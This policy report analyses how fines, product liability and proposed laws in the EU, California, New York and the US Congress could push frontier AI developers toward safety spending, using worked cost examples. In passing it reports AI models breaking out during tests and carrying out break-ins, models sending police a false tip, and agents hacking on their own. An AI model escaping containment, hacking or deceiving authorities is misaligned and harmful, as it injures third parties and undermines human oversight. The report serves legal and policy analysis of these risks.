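OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their models' break-ins. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It had fined neither company, and a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information"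 so far.

Any fine over the break-ins would face a legal objection, because the Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. The Commission might argue that the companies assessed the risks badly during their internal research. If the exemption covers such tests, a developer could run a dangerous model inside the company without risking a fine, even if the model escaped repeatedly.

Officials also depend heavily on what developers tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups warn that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and urge the EU to build the capacity to check them. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Before enforcement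 began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. That is probably enough to visit every frontier developer each year, but not to follow all their internal tests.

### Suing over software in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker is strictly liable for harm that a defect causes, and a developer whose defective model is part of another company's product can be liable alongside that company. Countries can no longer cap a maker's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect, which the old rules let them do at 70 million euros or more.

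Under the directive, individuals can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they used it only for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data they didn't use professionally. They can't claim for purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy, and companies can't claim at all.

Under these limits, what the company would owe for the 10 billion dollar accident in the worked example depends on the kind of harm. Customers whose records are stolen get nothing under the directive, though they might under the GDPR, and a bank that loses money because of a faulty model gets nothing under the directive either. If the accident injures people and destroys their homes, the company could owe the full 10 billion. Even if every eligible victim won, the company would buy the 50 million dollar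 safety programme only if the directive covered more than half of the harm.

The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company hand over evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the AI Act might make a developer easier to sue. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. If the presumptions raised victims' chance of winning from 30% to 60%, the company in the example would buy the programme instead of declining it, as long as the directive covered nearly all the harm.

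Under one important defence, a developer isn't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the developer's control. Countries may restrict this defence. Frontier developers will probably use it often, because their models behave in ways that surprise even experts. But the defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the developer didn't know about it, so a developer that skips a test its rivals know how to run can't use the defence for defects the test would have found.

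The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its makers supply without any commercial purpose. If a criminal uses a model to hurt someone and a defect in the model contributed to the harm, the criminal's part in it doesn't reduce the developer's liability.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people sue for negligence over AI. Under certain conditions, it would have made courts presume that a company's fault caused what its AI system did. It could also have helped people the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, such as victims of discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so those victims still have to rely on each country's negligence law.

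### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer that breaks these rules or makes false statements about such risks can owe up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Employees can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger, but members of the public cannot sue under the law.

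New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties. The legislature first approved penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill on condition that legislators cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Here too, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

Fines this small can't justify much safety spending on their own. OpenAI's 2025 turnover was about 13 billion dollars, or 1 million dollars roughly every 40 minutes. The company in the worked example would have to expect more than 50 California violations a year, each drawing the full penalty, for the programme to be worth buying.

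California also penalises developers for breaking their own plans, which gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to three months of outside testing can owe a penalty for stopping after two, but it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate testing". The strongest argument for both laws is that they produce information. A false statement to the state carries a penalty of at most 1 million dollars under SB 53, but it could harm the developer far more if it were used as evidence in a lawsuit or reported by journalists.

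### What US courts have decided

Plaintiffs have already used US product liability law against AI companies. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations, and she declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired the app's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They didn't disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the design was defective.

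Character.AI changed its app before the settlement, barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of another teenager sued it over his death. The lawsuits probably contributed to these safety measures, but federal regulators were also investigating children's use of chatbots at the time, and the press covered the deaths heavily, so the effect of liability is impossible to isolate. Neither company has said what the changes cost.

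Juries have awarded more over driver-assistance software. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one third responsible for a crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about 43 million dollars in compensation and 200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The total is a little less than one day of Tesla's sales. One such verdict has little financial effect on a company that size, but other juries could award as much again over the same failure, while a regulator would usually fine the company only once.

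### How much safety the maximum fine would buy

Fines under the AI Act could in principle be much larger. In 2025, OpenAI's turnover was about $13 billion, Anthropic's roughly $5 billion and Alphabet's $403 billion. The table multiplies each maximum fine by the 20% chance of detection from the worked example and by the 1.3% that noyb found for GDPR cases. Its figures are in millions of dollars.

| Developer | Maximum fine (3%) | Most it would spend if 20% of breaches are caught | Most it would spend if 1.3% are caught |
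| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 390 | 78 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 150 | 30 | 2 |
| Alphabet | 12,100 | 2,420 | 157 |

The company in the worked example has the same turnover as Anthropic had in 2025. The company would pay for the 50 million dollar programme only if officials caught at least one breach in three and always imposed the maximum penalty.

The chance of detecting a violation depends on the duty. Anyone can see whether a developer has published the summary of its training data that the Act requires, so the chance of detecting a missing summary is close to 100%. If a developer skips an internal test, officials will find out only if they ask for the records or an employee tells them. The same maximum fine is therefore a stronger incentive to publish documents than to run tests.

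Developers seldom publish what they spend on safety, so there is no good figure to compare with the table. Their promises are a poor substitute. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superhuman AI. It disbanded the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

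### Why delay costs more than testing

Many tests cost a developer far less than the delay they cause. According to Uuk, officials in Brussels have warned that fierce competition is leading developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing. The largest possible fine, 3% of turnover, equals about eleven days of sales. If a test delays a release by three months and the developer loses more than 12% of its sales in that time to a rival, the lost sales exceed the fine.

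Suppose two developers the size of OpenAI are each about to release a model. A safety test costs 5 million dollars and takes three months. If one developer waits while its rival goes ahead, it loses a fifth of its sales over those three months, or 650 million dollars. Half of that would have covered computing and other costs, so it loses 325 million in profit, and its rival gains the same amount. If both wait, each loses only 20 million, because some customers put off buying. The table shows what one developer gains or loses, in millions of dollars, if skipping the test brings a 20% chance of the maximum fine.

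| | It tests | It skips the test, no fine | It skips the test, with the fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival tests | −25 | +325 | +247 |
| Rival skips the test | −330 | 0 | −78 |

The expected fine of 78 million is nearly 16 times the price of the test, but the developer still does better by skipping the test, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both release untested models and expect to lose 78 million each, instead of the 25 million each they would lose if both tested. To change the outcome, officials would have to catch about nine in ten breaches, or the maximum fine would have to be several times larger.

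The numbers are invented, and some may be too pessimistic. A developer can run many tests during training without delaying the release. If a test took two weeks, releasing second would cost about 50 million dollars in lost profit, and the expected fine would be enough to make the test worthwhile. Customers may also be slower to leave than the example assumes, particularly businesses that have built their own software around one model.

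A developer's growth can make the fine more threatening than the table suggests. In EU competition law, the maximum fine depends on turnover in the year before the decision, not the year of the breach. If the Commission reads the AI Act the same way, and a developer's turnover doubles every year, a fine two years after the breach could be up to 1.56 billion dollars. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that is worth about 1.3 billion at the time of the breach, and catching 27% of breaches would be enough to deter them. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts the clock, up to ten years in total. Delay would therefore strengthen the fine for a fast-growing developer, although it weakened the GDPR's fines. A fine based on future turnover is little threat to a developer that expects to fail or fall behind.

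The 3% limit also deters some companies much more than others. Alphabet makes most of its money from advertising, so releasing a model late puts only a small part of its sales at risk, while the maximum fine is based on all of them. If Alphabet stood to gain the same 325 million by skipping the test, a 3% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except access to their models, so they have the most to gain from an early release relative to the fine they risk.

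An order to keep a model off the market would take away the early sales, but only within the EU, so a developer that gets ahead elsewhere may still think the breach worthwhile. Making a company give up its gains, as California is asking a court to do with OpenAI, would remove the temptation to release early without blocking the release. But the court would have to work out how much of the company's income came from releasing too early, and the company would have every reason to argue that almost none did.

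## The dispute over whether regulation or liability should lead for frontier AI

The fines in the new AI laws are small compared with what a developer can gain from an early release, so legislators who want more safety spending have to decide whether to strengthen regulation or liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that regulation should lead and lawsuits should fill the gaps. Weil replied three months later that liability should be the centrepiece.

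Van der Merwe and colleagues start from existing American negligence law, under which a developer whose carelessness injures people or damages property may already owe damages. Lawsuits can therefore do some good before any safety law exists. In one of their examples, a company asks its own model to write a computer worm during testing and fails to contain it. The break-ins of 2026 also began in tests, though they did far less damage than the worm in the example.

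They then argue that lawsuits can't be enough. Harm can be hard to trace to a developer, and damages can exceed what the developer owns. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they think full liability would be unfair. Some serious harms, such as election interference, don't injure anyone in a way that a court would compensate.

Weil thinks it makes more sense to charge AI developers for accidents that harm others than for the risks they take. He argues that nobody knows how much risk each decision by a developer adds, but people can often trace an accident to the system that caused it. With carbon dioxide, governments can tax emissions because they know roughly how much harm a ton does, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. Charging for accidents lets the developer, which knows its model best, choose the precautions.

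The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep lawsuits after a regulator exists, and Weil would add rules for harms that lawsuits can't reach. For example, if Meta published a model that helped a Chinese laboratory catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous system to stay ahead, no court would make Meta pay. The two sides disagree about whether regulation or liability should be the main instrument, and much of that disagreement depends on four factual questions.

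### Whether firms respond to distant lawsuits

Even a payment that is certain gives a company much less reason to spend on safety if it comes late. A typical mass lawsuit over medical devices lasts about seven years. If the company in the worked example had to pay the full 10 billion dollars seven years after the accident, and its money earned 10% a year, the safety programme would save it 51 million a year instead of 100 million. The programme costs 50 million, so the company would only just buy it. If the payment came a year later, the company would not buy the programme unless the court added interest.

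Pollution increased after the US Supreme Court protected parent companies from cleanup costs, which suggests that firms respond to liability they may not face for years. But the increase was modest, and other firms, such as suppliers of implant materials, have reacted to liability by leaving the market.

Liability also depends on the developer believing that its model is dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies keenest to release models will be those that judge their own models safest, rightly or wrongly. If the company in the example thinks accidents are ten times rarer than they are, it expects the programme to save only 10 million a year and decides not to fund it. A fine for lacking the programme would still work, because the company only has to believe that officials will catch it.

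Weil proposes countering overconfidence with compulsory insurance that grows with a model's capabilities, since an insurer would judge the risk more cautiously. This proposal is weak for now because insurers generally don't cover AI catastrophes.

### Whether officials can write useful rules in time

Weil expects some rules to be too strict and others too lax, because agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that train them. He also thinks developers would probably follow the clearly worthwhile rules anyway if they expected to pay for the harm. This is true only of developers that could pay. The company with 2 billion dollars, for example, turns down a programme that would prevent harm worth twice what the programme costs.

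The EU's record supports part of his criticism. Its legislators exempted research from the AI Act, and the first serious incidents after enforcement began involved models under test. But the European Commission could strengthen its inspection powers in July 2026 without reopening the Act. Officials can probably keep rules on testing, record-keeping and incident reporting current, while rules about how to build a model would become outdated much faster.

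Weil's argument is stronger on safety research. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and a rule can only require precautions that someone has already invented. Negligence has the same limit, because courts usually compare a defendant with established practice. Under strict liability, a developer gains from any new precaution that prevents harm. In the medical device studies, makers facing mass lawsuits filed more safety patents, which fits this argument. But those makers knew which injuries they had to prevent, and a developer worried about a catastrophe would know much less about what to prevent.

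### Whether courts can judge reasonable care

Judges and juries may struggle to decide whether a developer was careful enough. They can rely on experts and industry standards, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to AI companies. Courts also learn slowly, because most claims settle before judgment.

In December 2025 the Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) objected to a Senate bill that drew on lawsuits against chatbot makers, because no court had yet decided whether a chatbot's maker was liable. A month later Character.AI and Google settled with several families, so those cases ended without a ruling that could show other developers what reasonable care requires.

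Weil would avoid the problem through strict liability. But his near-miss awards would still require a jury to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, which he admits is the harder task.

American courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability on their own. They are reluctant to add to the short list of dangerous activities it covers, and usually stop applying it to a dangerous object once the maker has sold it. Weil therefore wants legislators to act first. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, has drafted a model bill imposing strict liability for catastrophic harm caused by the most powerful AI systems. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

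### Whether industry captures the regulator

A company can lobby one agency more easily than the courts of fifty states. Van der Merwe and colleagues count this as an advantage of lawsuits, but add that industries have also lobbied legislators to limit liability.

Politicians have weakened both regulation and liability. New York's governor insisted on smaller penalties in the state's AI law, and Illinois cut what workers could claim under its biometrics law. Congress exempted the makers of older aircraft and the suppliers of implant materials from many lawsuits. These cases show that choosing liability over regulation doesn't remove the issue from politics, though they don't prove industry capture, since some of the original sums may have been too high.

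### The administration's case for existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI would be safest if its creators were "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former chief White House adviser on AI, also argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

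The administration has paired this with voluntary promises. On 29 September, AI executives signed a White House document on safety that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A company doesn't owe anything for breaking a moral commitment. Ten days later, after Anthropic revealed that its models had sent the police a false tip during testing, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It didn't say what would happen to a company that refused.

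The best argument for relying on liability law is that it already exists and covers every developer, while a new agency would take years to set up. Many Republican senators also fear that new rules would let China catch up. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both be used against AI companies. He praised the flexibility of judge-made law but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

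Weil's argument supports the administration less than it seems to, because he wants Congress to change liability law, while Bessent and Sacks want to rely on existing law. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is difficult when an agent acted on its own. Eastland also found few precedents on whether the developer or the business using the model should pay.

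### Who could act under the bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both stronger liability and stronger regulation. None of the proposals in the table appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could act | Trigger | What the company would face | Stage reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act | Federal and state attorneys general | Hacking by an AI agent, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known it could hack | Criminal penalties and civil liability | Introduced by 1 October |
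| Trahan's CLAIM Act | People harmed | Harm by a developer's agent, even if the developer took reasonable care | Damages | Discussion draft, 7 October |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Commerce secretary | Failure to take reasonable steps to prevent harm | A block on the model | Under negotiation in September |
| Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act | Federal government | Breaking duties to plan, report and undergo audits | Civil penalties and court orders | Discussion draft, 4 June |
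| Bill circulated by Anthropic | Commerce Department, through a court | Imminent catastrophic risk | A block on the model | Leaked on 16 October, under revision |

The Hawley and Murphy bill fills the gap over intent. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. A business that uses an agent would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause such damage. The "should have known" standard would stop a developer from avoiding liability by not testing. Murphy also said that executives could go to prison. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

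Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Under strict liability, victims would not have to argue over reasonable care, but they would still have to show which agent harmed them. In the worked example, the company would buy the programme only if the change raised its chance of having to pay to more than 50%. The company with 2 billion dollars would decline it even then.

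In the Senate talks, by contrast, negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Officials could then apply the reasonable care standard before an accident, whereas courts apply it afterward, but they would have to judge it with even less evidence than a jury has.

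Anthropic's bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware. The Next Web reported in October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the government would have to convince a court that the catastrophic risk was imminent. That requirement would keep officials from stopping almost any model by citing a tiny chance of extinction. It would also make it hard for the government to block a model before its developer publishes the weights. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

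Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed daily penalties, which suit breaches that become more profitable the longer they last. In the earlier example of two rival developers, a company gained about 350 million dollars by skipping a three-month test that its rival ran. A daily penalty would have to exceed about 4 million dollars to remove that gain if officials were certain to detect the breach, and nearly 20 million if they detected one breach in five.

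### When federal law overrides state law

American tort law is mostly state law, so a federal statute that overrode state lawsuits could remove the liability that Bessent and Sacks rely on. The effect would depend on the statute's wording. The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it doesn't target AI, but the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois probably would not.

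Ending those state laws would remove only small fines, since California's stop at 1 million dollars per violation. In return, large developers everywhere would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Ending negligence lawsuits would matter much more, because at the odds used earlier in the worked example, the fine needed to make the company buy the programme would rise from 100 million dollars to 250 million.

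Supporters of a single national law say that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) presents a model statute that would set a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules while reinforcing judge-made liability. This is more consistent than overriding both state rules and judge-made liability, because lawsuits would still give developers a reason to be careful while legislators learn.

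Critics want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports asked the Senate for binding standards and independent audits, and warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) also rejected the Great American AI Act as it stood, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

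### Compliance defences and safe harbours

A compliance defence protects a company from lawsuits if it followed the regulator's rules, and a safe harbour protects one that voluntarily takes a step such as undergoing an audit. At present, compliance is normally evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof of it.

The case for a safe harbour is that liability can penalise developers for investigating dangers and recording what they find, because those records may become evidence for future plaintiffs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that could encourage companies to be open about their practices.

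Whether immunity raises or lowers safety spending depends on what the audit requires. Suppose an audit costs the company in the worked example 5 million dollars a year and protects it from all lawsuits. The table gives the company's yearly cost in millions of dollars.

| What the company does | Victims win 30% of the time | Victims win 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60 | 120 |
| Buys the programme | 80 | 110 |
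| Buys the programme and passes an audit that requires it | 55 | 55 |
| Passes an audit that checks only paperwork | 5 | 5 |

Without a safe harbour, the company buys the programme only if victims win 60% of the time. If a safe harbour requires the strict audit, the company buys the programme at either win rate, because doing so removes all its liability. If it requires only the paperwork audit, the company never buys the programme. The audit standard therefore determines whether the law works, so whoever writes it is the obvious target for lobbying.

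Even with the strict audit, an immune company has no reason to buy the further precaution from an earlier example, which costs 10 million a year and prevents 20 million in harm. A company that expected to pay for harm 60% of the time would buy it. Van der Merwe and colleagues make the same objection to conditional immunity, and fear that it would stop safety practice from improving while the field is still young. Legislators could reduce the problem by letting the protection expire after a year or two, or by limiting it to punitive damages.

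Some proposals would protect developers without requiring anything in return. One "light-touch" federal framework described by The Fulcrum would free developers from responsibility when third parties misuse their tools, and would avoid open-ended liability that could produce too many lawsuits. The developer decides what safeguards a criminal has to get past and is often the only party with money to pay damages, though supporters can say that the criminal is the one at fault. If developers were exempt from liability for misuse, they would save nothing in damages by making their models harder to misuse.

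Developers can also shift liability by contract. The Future of Life Institute says that frontier companies use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model. If a start-up with 50 million dollars agreed to bear the cost of the 10 billion dollar accident, the developer's expected damages would fall to almost nothing, as long as victims couldn't sue the developer directly. The institute's second model bill, on product liability, would void such contracts (Future of Life Institute, 2026).
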